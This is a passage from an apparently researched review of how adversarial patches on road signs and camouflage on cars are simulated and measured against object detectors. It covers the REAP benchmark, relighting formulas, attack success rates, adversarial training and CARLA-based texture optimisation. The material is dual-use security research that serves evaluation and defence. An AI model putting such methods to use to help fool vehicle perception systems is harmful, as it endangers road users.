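nuScenes labels 23 kinds of object, including traffic cones and barriers, but no traffic signs. It can support tests of a painted truck or an object on the road, and its sensors' calibration was refreshed about twice a week during recording. According to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), its companion nuImages adds 93,000 labelled camera images with more variety, including rain, snow and night. KITTI, from 2012, is much smaller and has no night or rain.

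Licences limit what a team can do with the altered images. Anyone may use nuScenes for non-commercial research, but its share-alike terms require people who publish adapted material to release it under the same licence. Ertler and colleagues offer their dataset free for academic research. A manufacturer that wants to test a commercial product may therefore need separate permission or its own recordings.

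### What more images cannot repair

If the program that draws the patch makes it too bright or too sharp, the error affects every image. Suppose the true success rate is 60% and this error raises the measured rate to 80%. With 10 signs, chance typically shifts the result by about 13 points. With 10,000 signs, it shifts the result by less than half a point, so the study would report about 80% with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true rate of 60%.

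Yuan and Zhang found an error of this kind when they compared patches pasted flat onto images with photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. Over all views, the success rates agreed fairly well. But in close views from a steep angle, the pasted patches often worked and the printed ones almost never did. More pasted images from those angles would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Printed patches are still needed to find such errors, and a few dozen pairs of real and rendered images can reveal a large error.

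A weak attack causes an error in the other direction, because the measured success rate applies only to the patches the researchers found, and a more skilful attacker may find better ones. Hingun and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each sign and called the result an upper bound on what their other attacks could achieve. It would be a true upper bound only if the optimisation found the best patch for every sign. To save computing time, they ran it for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and the experiment still took about a week on one graphics processor.

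Another test by Hingun and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a robust detector from a weak attack. They covered whole signs with a patch. Five of six detectors failed on about 99% of the signs, but a version of the DINO detector that they had trained on patched images failed on only 66%. It may have recognised the signs by their outlines, since the 11 classes in this test differed mainly in shape and size. When they divided the signs into finer classes, its failure rate rose to 78%, which supports that explanation. But they also consider it possible that the attack found a poor patch.

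### From success rate to road risk

Even an unbiased success rate from the best possible attack is an average over the dataset's images, which are not a representative sample of ordinary driving. Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 interesting scenes by hand from about 15 hours of driving, including busy junctions, construction sites and jaywalkers. Ertler and colleagues preferred photographs with signs in them. Both choices make sense for training a detector, but they change the average success rate.

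Researchers who know an attack's success rate in each condition can weight those rates to match real traffic. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of signs by day and 60% by night. A dataset with equal numbers of day and night examples gives an overall rate of 40%. For a fleet that does 10% of its driving at night, the rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%.

Tests on image sequences can show how often a detector misses a sign throughout a car's approach, which a per-image miss rate cannot. Suppose a detector misses patched signs in 30% of images. If it misses 30% of the signs in every frame and always detects the rest, 30% of approaches go wrong. If it instead misses every sign in a random 30% of frames, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. The two detectors pose very different dangers despite having the same miss rate per image.

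A rough estimate of the added risk per kilometre is then

$$R=\lambda\,q\,s\,h$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of such signs per kilometre, $q$ the share of them that carry a patch, $s$ the probability that the car misreads a patched sign for long enough to matter, and $h$ the probability that this leads to a crash. With one stop sign every 2 kilometres, one patched sign in a million, a 30% chance of a misreading and a 1% chance of a crash after it, the result is one crash in about 670 million kilometres. All four inputs are invented. A large dataset of sequences can help to estimate $s$, but it contains no information about $q$, which depends on how many people put patches on signs and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

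The formula also assumes that patches land on signs at random. An attacker who wants to cause a crash would choose a sign, a patch and a junction that work well together. For such an attack, the rate for the most vulnerable group of signs is more informative than the average rate.

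## How can a patch be drawn realistically onto signs in road photographs?

A road photograph already shows a real sign in real light, so a program that simulates a patch attack only has to add the patch. It must scale the patch to the sign, tilt it to the same angle and match its brightness to the scene. For the REAP benchmark, Hingun and colleagues prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 Mapillary Vistas photographs so that anyone can add their own patch this way.

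The paper sorts the signs in two ways. REAP uses the 100 most common sign types, and REAP-S uses 11 classes defined by shape and size, such as octagons or small diamonds. The first version of the paper, from 2022, had only the 11 classes and called them REAP, so its results correspond to the REAP-S results in the 2023 version.

### From a mask to a tilted patch

Because Vistas does not label sign types, Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, where it was right about 98% of the time, and used it to guess the type of each Vistas sign. A program then takes these steps for each sign:

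1. It traces the contour of the mask.
2. It computes the convex hull, which is the outline a rubber band would take around the contour. This fills notches left by a careless annotation or by a branch in front of the sign's edge.
3. It fits an ellipse to the hull. If the ellipse fits badly, the sign is not round, and the program fits a polygon instead.
4. It compares the fitted shape with the classifier's guess and flags the sign for a person if the two disagree.
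5. It marks four keypoints. On a polygon these are chosen corners, and on a round sign they are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

The team then looked at every annotation and corrected the wrong ones by hand.

The keypoints determine the perspective transform, which maps a flat front view of the sign onto the sign in the photograph. A point $(x,y)$ in the front view lands at

$$u=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad v=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

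The eight numbers $h_1$ to $h_8$ describe where this sign stands and how it is tilted. The shared denominator makes the far side of a tilted sign smaller than the near side. Each keypoint gives one equation for $u$ and one for $v$, so four keypoints are just enough to solve for all eight numbers. A triangular sign has only three corners, so the team used an affine transform, in which $h_7$ and $h_8$ are zero and parallel lines stay parallel. A round sign appears as an ellipse, which looks the same however the sign is turned about its centre, so the outline is not enough to determine the patch's rotation.

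Once the eight numbers are fixed, each drawn pixel is a weighted sum of patch pixels, as in the renderings of Athalye and colleagues. An attacker can therefore optimise the patch through the drawing step.

Hingun and colleagues specify patches in inches, because an attacker's sticker stays the same size whatever sign it is put on. They had to assume a standard size for each class of sign, and chose the one that US guidelines prescribe for expressways. For stop signs this is 36 inches, but stop signs also come in 24, 30 and 48 inches. A 10-inch patch covers 2.25 times as large a share of a 24-inch sign as of a 36-inch one. The photographs also come from many countries with other standards. Expressway signs tend to be larger than those on ordinary streets, so the program probably draws more patches too small than too large, which would make the attacks look weaker than they are.

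### Matching the light

A patch file uses the full range of brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A sign photographed in the shade may span only a small part of that range, and an uncorrected patch on it would seem to glow. Hingun and colleagues correct this with two numbers per sign:

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta,\qquad \beta=q_{p},\qquad \alpha=q_{1-p}-q_{p}$$

Here $P$ is the patch, and $q_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the real sign's pixel values, so a share $p$ of them fall below it. The number $\beta$ sets the brightness of the darkest parts, and $\alpha$ sets the contrast. If the lower percentile on a shaded sign is 0.10 and the upper one is 0.60, then $\alpha$ is 0.50 and $\beta$ is 0.10. Black in the patch becomes 0.10, white becomes 0.60, and a medium grey of 0.50 becomes 0.35.

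The team used percentiles instead of the darkest and brightest pixels so that a few noisy pixels could not set the range. The 2022 version used the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the 2023 version the 20th and 80th.

The method applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the whole patch, so it cannot reproduce a shadow across half the sign or a bright reflection in one corner. It also applies them equally to red, green and blue, so it cannot reproduce the yellow cast of a street lamp. Hingun and colleagues deliberately used the same values for all three colours, because separate values would have changed the patch's hue.

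The percentiles could also be misleading on a white sign with a little black lettering. If the lettering covers less than a fifth of the surface, the 20th percentile can be close to white, and the program then draws the patch with almost no contrast. This would understate the attack's success on such signs. It may partly explain why relighting cut the ASR against Faster R-CNN so much on large rectangles in the 2022 results, from 47.6% to 16.7%, but the published numbers cannot confirm this.

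Finally, the program combines the patch with the photograph:

$$X' = t_g(M)\odot t_g(P_{\text{relit}})+(1-t_g(M))\odot X$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $M$ is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, $t_g$ is the perspective transform and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The transform softens the edge of the mask, so the patch's border blends into the sign. The formula does not account for objects in front of the sign, so the patch covers any twig that crosses its area.

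### How close are the drawn patches to printed ones?

Hingun and colleagues tested the drawing method on 44 pairs of photographs. They took 11 real signs, one per class, to four places with different light and photographed each sign with and without a printed patch. They then drew the same patch onto the patch-free photograph in each pair and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch.

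To assess the geometry, they measured the distance between the corners of the drawn patch and those of the printed one. The root mean square error in image coordinates was 1.13 for the perspective transform, 1.35 for the affine transform and 1.72 for only shifting and scaling the patch. To assess the lighting, they compared pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The average error was 0.110 for the percentile method, 0.113 for fitting a polynomial to the pixel values and 0.117 for matching their average and spread. The standard deviation across the 44 pairs was about 0.035, so these differences are too small to show which lighting method is best.

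The team marked the keypoints by hand, so this test does not measure errors in the steps that automatically derive keypoints from a mask. More importantly, it compares corners and pixels, not the detector's output. Two drawings can be equally close to a photograph in pixel values and still have very different effects on a detector.

Hingun and colleagues also show how large that difference can be. They drew patches on small diamonds with several relighting methods and measured the average precision of Faster R-CNN, where a lower value means a stronger attack. The percentile method gave 53.3, a polynomial method 38.8 and the method that matches average and spread 33.0, although their pixel errors were similar, at 0.110, 0.118 and 0.117. In the percentile method, moving from the 5th to the 30th percentile raised YOLOF's mAP under attack from 41.7 to 50.4, because a narrower range gives the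 patch less contrast. Finding out which of these numbers is right would require running the detectors on many pairs of drawn and printed patches.

Printed patches also respond to light in a way that a brightness correction may miss. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 patches against person detectors under five levels of light and took 540 pictures with a phone. The patches became less effective as the light got brighter. In REAP, a brightly lit sign usually has a wide range of pixel values, so the program draws a high-contrast patch on it. If strong light causes glare or washes out the print on a real patch, the drawn patch will be more effective than the real one.

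### What the patches did to the detectors

For each class of sign, Hingun and colleagues optimised one patch on 50 photographs and tested it on the rest. In the 2022 version, they used the algorithm of Chen and colleagues to attack Faster R-CNN, and the algorithm of Eykholt and colleagues to attack YOLOv5, a later YOLO model. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the 11 classes, for real signs in the photographs and for synthetic signs, which are clean drawings that the team pasted into the photographs.

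| Patch size | Faster R-CNN, real signs | Faster R-CNN, synthetic signs | YOLOv5, real signs | YOLOv5, synthetic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 24.7% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 72.2% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 40.5% | 67.7% | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 76.2% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 100% |

Patch size therefore matters a great deal. The 2022 version concludes that clearly visible patches fool undefended detectors on less than 25% of signs, but this holds only for the smallest patch and only if every sign has equal weight, which gives rates of 17.7% and 24.9%. If every class has equal weight instead, as in the table, the rate for YOLOv5 is 44.4%.

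The 2023 version covers Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. On REAP, with its 100 sign types, a 10-by-10-inch patch raised the FNR of the undefended detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points. For REAP-S, Hingun and colleagues report a rise of 8 to 12 points in their text but about 23 to 32 in their table. The table is more believable, because the same patches had an average ASR of 28% to 39%. If a detector finds 85 of 100 signs without a patch, an ASR of 28% makes it miss about 24 of those, which raises its FNR by about 24 points. With two 10-by-20-inch patches, the ASR on REAP-S was 82% to 86%.

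Hingun and colleagues expected REAP-S to be the easier benchmark for a detector, so the larger rise there is surprising. One possible reason is that a 10-inch patch covers a large part of small diamond, small rectangular and square signs. These are 3 of the 11 classes in REAP-S, so they count for over a quarter of the average.

The next table shows how much this matters by listing, for each class of sign, the share of the sign that a 10-by-10-inch patch covers and the patch's success rate on REAP-S. The shares are calculated from the standard size that the benchmark assigns to each class. The table leaves out pentagons and diamonds because their listed width and height do not determine their area.

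| Sign class | Share of sign under the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| Triangle | 18% | 65.7% | 58.7% | 11.1% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 65.6% | 92.3% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 23.8% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 41.4% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
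| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 2.9% |

The attack usually succeeds at least half the time when the patch covers 18% or more of the sign. On the larger signs, where the patch covers a smaller share, the success rate never reaches half. The pattern also holds among signs of the same shape. Faster R-CNN failed on 89.1% of small diamonds and 6.1% of large ones.

A sign's shape also affects how often the attack succeeds. The patch covers nearly the same share of an upside-down triangle as of a medium rectangle, but it rarely works on the triangle. No other class has the triangle's outline, whereas a detector can easily mistake a medium rectangle for a small or large one, which counts as a successful attack. Some of the successes on small diamonds may likewise be signs that the detector found but classified as large diamonds.

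### Why synthetic signs give higher success rates

Earlier digital tests often used a single clean drawing of a sign. Hingun and colleagues built such a test for comparison, placing the drawing at random in a photograph, rotating it by up to 15 degrees and leaving its brightness unchanged. In the 2022 table above, success rates are 15 to 28 points higher on these synthetic signs than on real ones. The gap is wider in the 2023 version. For a 10-inch patch, the average success rate against YOLOF was 88.6% on synthetic signs and 38.9% on real ones, and against Faster R-CNN it was 73.1% and 39.2%.

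The gap between synthetic and real success rates varies by sign class, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant, and the synthetic test doesn't show which signs are vulnerable. Against YOLOF, eight of the 11 classes had a synthetic success rate of at least 99.9%. On real signs, the rates for the same eight classes ranged from 11.7% for large rectangles to 89.0% for small diamonds. The synthetic rates also depend on settings that each research team chooses. For many signs, changing the range of rotation shifted the rate by up to 20% to 40%.

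Lighting explains part of the gap between real and synthetic signs. When Hingun and colleagues drew patches on real signs without relighting them, the ASR in the 2022 version rose from 24.7% to 36.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 44.4% to 52.0% for YOLOv5. This is about half of the gap for Faster R-CNN and about a quarter for YOLOv5. (The paper's text gives increases of 15 and 10 points, which match the averages that weight every sign equally.) The rest probably comes from the variety of real signs. Real signs in a class such as "circle" have many different designs, and some are dirty, faded or partly hidden. One patch has to work on all of them, whereas the synthetic test has only one clean design per class.

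Tilt mattered much less. When the program only shifted and scaled the patch, without tilting it, the ASR stayed at 24.7% for Faster R-CNN and rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for YOLOv5. Yuan and Zhang found that geometric transformations provided nearly all of the gain from EOT, but they varied the views used to optimise the patch and then tested it from many directions, some of them steep. Hingun and colleagues changed only how the program drew a finished patch, and a small tilt hardly alters the drawing because most of the signs face the road and therefore the camera.

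Hingun and colleagues also name the patch's position as one of the most important factors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a much larger study of position, with about 110 million classifications of images from ImageNet, a general photo collection. A program moved ten ready-made patches across each picture in steps of two pixels. But it pasted them upright and flat, anywhere in the frame, so the resulting map of weak spots is little help in predicting where on a stop sign a sticker would do most harm.

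These comparisons are all between simulations. Calling the synthetic test's result an "overestimate" assumes that REAP is more accurate. It probably is, because it uses real signs and its drawn patches look roughly like printed ones, but nobody has shown that its success rates match those of printed patches on the same signs.

### Training on patched images

The benchmark's renderer is fast and differentiable, so researchers can also use it to train detectors. In adversarial training, a program attacks the detector again and again while it is learning and trains it to give the right answer on the attacked images. The objective is

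$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\;L\big(f_\theta(x\oplus t(p)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters and $L$ for its ordinary training loss, which is large when the detector is wrong. The inner step looks for the patch $p$ that does most damage to the current detector, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage.

Adversarial training worked well against 10-inch patches on REAP-S. Hingun and colleagues compared two attack algorithms, RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and DPatch, which also disturbs the bounding boxes' positions and object scores. Against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the most successful of the four combinations of algorithm and optimisation method had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 41.2%. This fell to 5.1% after training on DPatch attacks and to 8.4% after training on RP2 attacks. Hingun and colleagues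 describe the loss of accuracy on clean signs as minor.

Some results were again worse than the averages. The Faster R-CNN trained on RP2 still failed on up to 37.3% of small rectangles. Robustness against one algorithm did not fully carry over to the other. A YOLOF trained on DPatch failed on at most 12.7% of signs under DPatch, but on 17.7% under RP2. Training did not protect Faster R-CNN or YOLOF against the patches that covered whole signs.

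Hingun and colleagues are cautious about these results. Optimising a separate patch for each sign raised the ASR by about 10 points for the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, but by only 2.6 points for the trained DINO. They write that detectors may be more robust than researchers expect, which would make a good defence easier to build, or that published attack algorithms may be far from the best possible. Either could explain a low success rate after training.

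Results on people suggest that training on patches alone is not always enough. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, then attacked it with the person patch of Thys and colleagues, optimising each attack against the defended detector. Under attack, an ordinary detector had an average precision of 37.3%, and one trained on patches alone did no better, at 35.4%. Adding faint noise over the whole image during training raised this to 72.8%, and also confining each training patch to the parts where the detector was most sensitive raised it to 77.6%. Without any attack, this last detector scored 95.4%.

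This doesn't directly test the REAP result, because people vary much more in appearance than road signs do, and the training patches of Li and colleagues had limited intensity, while a printed patch can use any colour. Hingun and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of patch on a few simple shapes, and their success may depend on that match. The detector trained on patches alone fell below 2% average precision against clothing covered in an adversarial texture, which none of the training patches resembled.

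Other kinds of defence did worse than the best adversarial training. Most try to find the patch and blank it out, or to reduce its effect inside the model. Li and colleagues tested ten such methods with attacks that took the defence into account, and none kept the average precision above 65% against the person patch. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 94,000 patched images of people and also found that such attacks could get past most of them. They did not test adversarial training.

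Li and colleagues tested mainly on image files. They argue that this is sufficient because attacks usually succeed less often after printing, so a defence that holds against the digital patch should also hold against the printed one. This is reasonable for deciding whether a defence works against a particular attack, but it doesn't help estimate how often a printed patch would succeed on the road. For that purpose, overestimating an attack's strength threefold is as misleading as underestimating it.

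### Are patches a smaller threat than researchers believed?

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks "may present a smaller threat than previously believed", because the 10-inch patch failed on most signs while other digital attacks succeed almost every time. In the 2022 version, they add that people would probably notice and remove a patch of 10 inches or more.

The evidence supports only the claim that small patches on large signs fail more often than the synthetic tests suggested. Earlier physical tests do not contradict this, because they used larger patterns. Chen and colleagues altered the whole red area of the sign, and the 2022 version describes the stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues as about the size of its two 10-by-20-inch patches. At that size, REAP-S gives success rates of 76% to 86%, close to what those two teams reported for printed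 stickers. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to think that the printed tests exaggerated the success of patches of the same size.

Physical tests still use patches that cover much of the sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a 35 mph speed limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers each classified four photographs, taken from 76 to 458 centimetres away, and were right in 6 of the 16 cases. With the paper's proposed defence, they were right in 12. Sixteen results from one sign are too few to estimate a success rate, but a 10-inch patch covers about the same share of the square and triangular signs in REAP-S, where it also often succeeded.

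Several choices in the benchmark probably make the attacks look weak. The optimiser used only 50 photographs per class, but an attacker targeting a particular sign can take as many as they like. For most of the 2023 experiments, Hingun and colleagues used DPatch with an optimiser that did consistently well against the adversarially trained detectors. Of the four combinations they tried, this one was the least successful against the ordinary YOLOF and DINO. The most successful combination raises the attack success rate against YOLOF from 38.9% to 48.0%.

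The two versions of the paper show how much the attack algorithm can matter. In 2022, a 10-inch patch made Faster R-CNN fail on 2.5% of octagons. In 2023, it failed on 27.7%, with the same benchmark photographs and patch size. The team had changed the attack algorithm, the relighting and the method for setting the confidence threshold. The new relighting cannot explain the rise, because it weakened the patches by reducing their contrast. Whatever caused the rise, the 2022 version would have led readers to think stop signs were nearly immune.

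Other choices work in the opposite direction. The program can draw colours that no printer can produce. The team also trained the detectors without data augmentation, random changes to training images that many developers use to make a model less sensitive to small differences. They write that augmentation would probably have made the detectors more robust. The three detectors are also old, since Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and even DINO from 2022. The benchmark cannot show how perception models in 2026 cars would respond until someone tests them on it.

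A 10-inch patch is easy to see, which limits how long it stays on a sign but does not change what a car detects while it is there. Its visibility is therefore a weak argument that the threat is smaller.

Three years after REAP, new attacks are still published with simpler tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed their patch at the centre of each object in general photo collections and scaled it to a fixed share of the object. On one collection, three detectors had an average mAP of 28.3 with this patch, compared with 54.2 with a plain grey patch and 32.1 with the patch of Thys and colleagues. Because the patch grows with the object, these results don't show how large a sticker an attacker would need. Zhu and colleagues also tested their patch in CARLA and in print, but for these tests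 they show example pictures without success rates.

The main criticism of REAP comes from Yuan and Zhang, who call such benchmarks "image-centric". REAP can draw the same patch on thousands of signs, but each photograph shows a sign from only one position. It therefore cannot show whether a patch that hides a stop sign at 30 metres still hides it at 20 metres, when the car still has room to brake.

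## How is a manipulated object placed in a synthetic world?

A game-engine simulator can draw a sign from any position, because the whole street exists in the program as a three-dimensional model. Most of the studies below use CARLA, an open-source simulator for driving research, released in 2017, that draws its images with the video-game engine Unreal Engine 4. Researchers can put a patched billboard or a painted car into CARLA and view it from every side. Designing the pattern is harder, because Unreal computes an image from a texture but cannot work backwards from the image to a more effective texture.

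### What CARLA provides

Researchers use Python scripts to load one of several ready-made towns in CARLA, place vehicles and pedestrians in it, and mount virtual cameras on a car. They also set the weather, including sun height, fog density, rain and road wetness. Changing a car's paint takes more work. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) had to modify CARLA's code to do it in *DTA*.

CARLA also supplies labels that people would have to draw by hand on real photographs. One virtual camera records the class of the object at every pixel, and another records its distance from the camera. CARLA can compute a three-dimensional box around every object in the town, including those hidden behind walls. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *CARLA-GEAR* (2024), therefore had to write their own rules to decide which objects the camera could see.

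A script's random choices depend on a starting number called the seed. Reusing the seed puts the same cars and pedestrians in the same places, so researchers can produce two images that differ only in the texture of one surface, which they can't do in outdoor tests with printed signs.

### Images without gradients

To improve a texture $\tau$ step by step, a program needs to know how the loss $J$ changes with each of the texture's colours. By the chain rule, this is

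$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tau}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \tau}$$

where $x$ is the image. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the first factor, the effect of each image pixel on the loss, from the detector. The second factor is the effect of each texture colour on each image pixel, and Unreal does not calculate it.

Researchers could estimate the second factor by changing one colour value at a time and rendering the scene again each time. A pattern of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, so one step would require 769 images from a single viewpoint. Nesti and colleagues needed about eight minutes to generate 50 images with their labels. At that speed, each step would take about two hours.

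Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, searched without gradients for a small mosaic, which their program enlarged and repeated over the car. When Suryanto and colleagues tested this method for the DTA paper, it cut the EfficientDet-D0 detector's average precision (AP) from 0.98 to 0.46. A random pattern alone cut it to 0.62, so less than a third of the fall came from the search.

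Most other methods replace part of Unreal with a differentiable component, which can distort the results in two ways. If researchers count successes in the simplified images, they will usually overstate the attack, because the optimiser has fitted the texture to conditions that the full simulator does not reproduce. Optimising in simplified images but counting successes in Unreal avoids this error, but may understate what an attacker with a better renderer could do.

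### Pasting the pattern over a placeholder

The simplest method is to have the engine draw a plain green rectangle where the patch will go. A program then warps the patch onto the rectangle, much as in REAP, using the exact corner positions from the simulator. This step is differentiable, so the program can also optimise the patch. If the program replaces only the green pixels, a pedestrian in front of the rectangle also stays in front of the patch.

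DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, used green-screen images from CARLA in GARD, a programme on defences against adversarial attacks. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu et al., 2024), the GARD evaluation scored only patches pasted into these images. Xu and colleagues wanted CARLA to render the patches as part of the scene, but the published images lacked the necessary scene data, so they recreated the scenes and produced a set of 20 images.

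A pasted patch isn't affected by the light in the scene, so it doesn't darken in the shadow of a building or reflect the sun. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a patch that looks unrealistic when pasted and fails to fool the detector when Unreal renders it on the object. One example cannot show how often this happens, but the patches in REAP also succeeded more often without relighting, so success rates measured on pasted images probably overstate how well the attack works.

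### Training a network to imitate the simulator

*CAMOU*, by Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, keeps the simulator and trains a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, the network predicts how confidently the detector will recognise the painted car. The method alternates between training the network on patterns that the simulator has rendered and the detector has scored, and using the network's gradients to search for a pattern with a lower predicted score.

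Shadows, reflections and objects in front of the car all affect the network's training images. But the network is trained on a limited number of patterns, and its predictions may be wrong for patterns unlike them. The optimiser can then choose a pattern whose predicted score is low but whose actual score is high. If the researchers run the final test in the simulator itself, this error makes the attack less successful than it could be.

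Later comparisons agree with this, although they come from teams with competing methods. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested several patterns in CARLA against YOLOv3. The detector's AP was 91% for unaltered cars, 70% for a random pattern, 60% for an ordinary, unoptimised camouflage pattern and 59% for CAMOU. It was 33% for DTA and 20% for ACTIVE, which both use gradients through a renderer.

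Gradients do not always help this much. In the DTA team's own test, YOLOv4 had an AP of 0.76 against their pattern and 0.77 against the mosaic that Wu and colleagues' method found without gradients.

### Wrapping a flat picture around a car

To draw a painted car, a simulator needs a rule for mapping a flat texture onto a curved body. Simulators represent the car as a mesh of small triangles. UV mapping gives each corner of a triangle a position on the texture, written as two numbers between 0 and 1, with $u$ measured across the image and $v$ down it. The texture position of any point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners' texture positions.

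Suppose a triangle on the car door has corners at $(0.25,\,0.50)$, $(0.50,\,0.50)$ and $(0.25,\,0.75)$. A point that gets half its weight from the first corner and a quarter from each of the others lies at

$$u=0.5\cdot0.25+0.25\cdot0.50+0.25\cdot0.25=0.3125$$

$$v=0.5\cdot0.50+0.25\cdot0.50+0.25\cdot0.75=0.5625$$

On a texture of 256 by 256 pixels, this is column 80 and row 144. If that pixel is red, that spot on the door has red paint wherever the camera is.

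UV mapping lets the optimiser set a different colour for every part of the car, but the map is specific to one car model, so the same texture would be scrambled on another.

World-aligned mapping avoids this by repeating a small square pattern over the body like tiles. ACTIVE uses a version called triplanar mapping, which projects the tiles from three directions and weights each projection by the direction the surface faces. A door faces sideways, so it takes its colours almost entirely from the side projection. Suppose the tiles are 0.5 metres wide, and a point on the door lies 1.30 metres along the car and 0.70 metres above the ground. Two whole tiles fit into 1.30 metres with 0.30 left over, and one fits into 0.70 metres with 0.20 left over, so the point takes the colour 60% of the way across the pattern and 40% of the way up. The same pattern can go onto any car, truck or bus.

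Either rule determines which texture pixel $k(i)$ appears at image pixel $i$. In a simplified model of the lighting, similar to REAP's relighting but with separate values for every pixel, the colour there is

$$x_i=a_i\,\tau_{k(i)}+b_i$$

where $a_i$ is the brightness of the light on the paint and $b_i$ is light that the glossy surface adds, such as a reflection of the sky. Suppose two neighbouring texture pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.3$, they appear as 0.4 and 0.7, so half the contrast is gone. If the renderer leaves out these effects, the optimiser works with a pattern that has twice the contrast it will have in the simulator.

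### Drawing the car separately

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) pastes a rendered car into images from CARLA, using 12,500 images to optimise the car's texture and 3,000 to test it. For each image, a differentiable renderer draws the camouflaged car from the recorded camera position, and a segmentation network makes a mask of the original car. The program then puts the new car inside the mask and keeps the CARLA image everywhere else, as REAP does with a patch. If a tree hides part of the original car, an accurate mask leaves that part out, so the tree also hides that part of the new car. The original car's shadow also remains on the road.

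The bodywork no longer matches the scene because the renderer uses its own light source and omits shadows from nearby buildings and reflections of the street. In the composite images, the camouflage cut YOLOv5's share of correct detections from 92% to 32%.

In the ACTIVE paper, Suryanto and colleagues checked whether such results held when Unreal rendered the finished textures. They also tested DAS, an earlier camouflage that covers only parts of the car and was made with the same renderer as FCA. The table gives YOLOv3's AP for the car, which was 99.6% without camouflage. Lower values mean a more successful attack.

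| Camouflage | AP in the method's own images | AP when Unreal draws the car |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| FCA | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE | 1.3% | 7.3% |

All four camouflages were less effective in Unreal. FCA lowered AP by 48 points in its own images but by only 7 in Unreal, where reflections covered much of the texture. DTA kept about 70% of its effect and ACTIVE about 94%. The test is good evidence that a simple renderer can greatly overstate an attack's effect, but it is weak evidence for ranking the methods, because it used one car model in one town and the team behind ACTIVE ran it.

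DTA retained more of its effect because it includes Unreal's lighting. Suryanto and colleagues trained a network to take an Unreal image of a car in one plain colour and predict the same view in another. To make the training images, they placed a car at 75 locations, viewed it from eight directions and painted it in 50 colours. The network derives lighting maps from each input image, and the program applies them to a new texture by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The maps play the same role as $a_i$ and $b_i$ above and can include shadows, reflections and the transparency of the windscreen.

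The network's mean squared error was 0.00068 at locations and in colours it had not seen. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 2.6% of the brightness range. But the test also used plain colours, so it did not measure whether a pattern lands on the right part of the car. DTA places its pattern with a simple projection that fits the car's flat surfaces. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that this projection can be inaccurate on complicated shapes.

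Triplanar mapping improves the placement. ACTIVE tested its changes to DTA's method on textured cars in CARLA. YOLOv3's AP was 60% with the original method. Triplanar mapping alone lowered it to 48%, as did random changes of scale, position, brightness and contrast during optimisation. Both changes together lowered it to 25%. Testing only the original method would have greatly understated what an attacker could achieve.

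Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, combined UV mapping with learned lighting. A differentiable renderer puts the texture on the car, and a network adjusts each pixel by multiplying it by one value and adding another. They trained the network on 69,120 CARLA images covering 16 weather conditions, which combine four sun heights with four fog densities. The next table shows how the lighting network and the varied weather affect YOLOv3's AP.

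| Images used to optimise the texture | Renderer alone | Renderer with lighting network |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Varied weather strengthened the attack only with the lighting network. Without that network, the renderer drew the same clear, evenly lit car into foggy and dark streets, and the attack became slightly weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the growing mismatch between car and background led the optimiser in the wrong direction. Adding conditions to a simulation can therefore make its results worse if the renderer cannot reproduce those conditions on the object.

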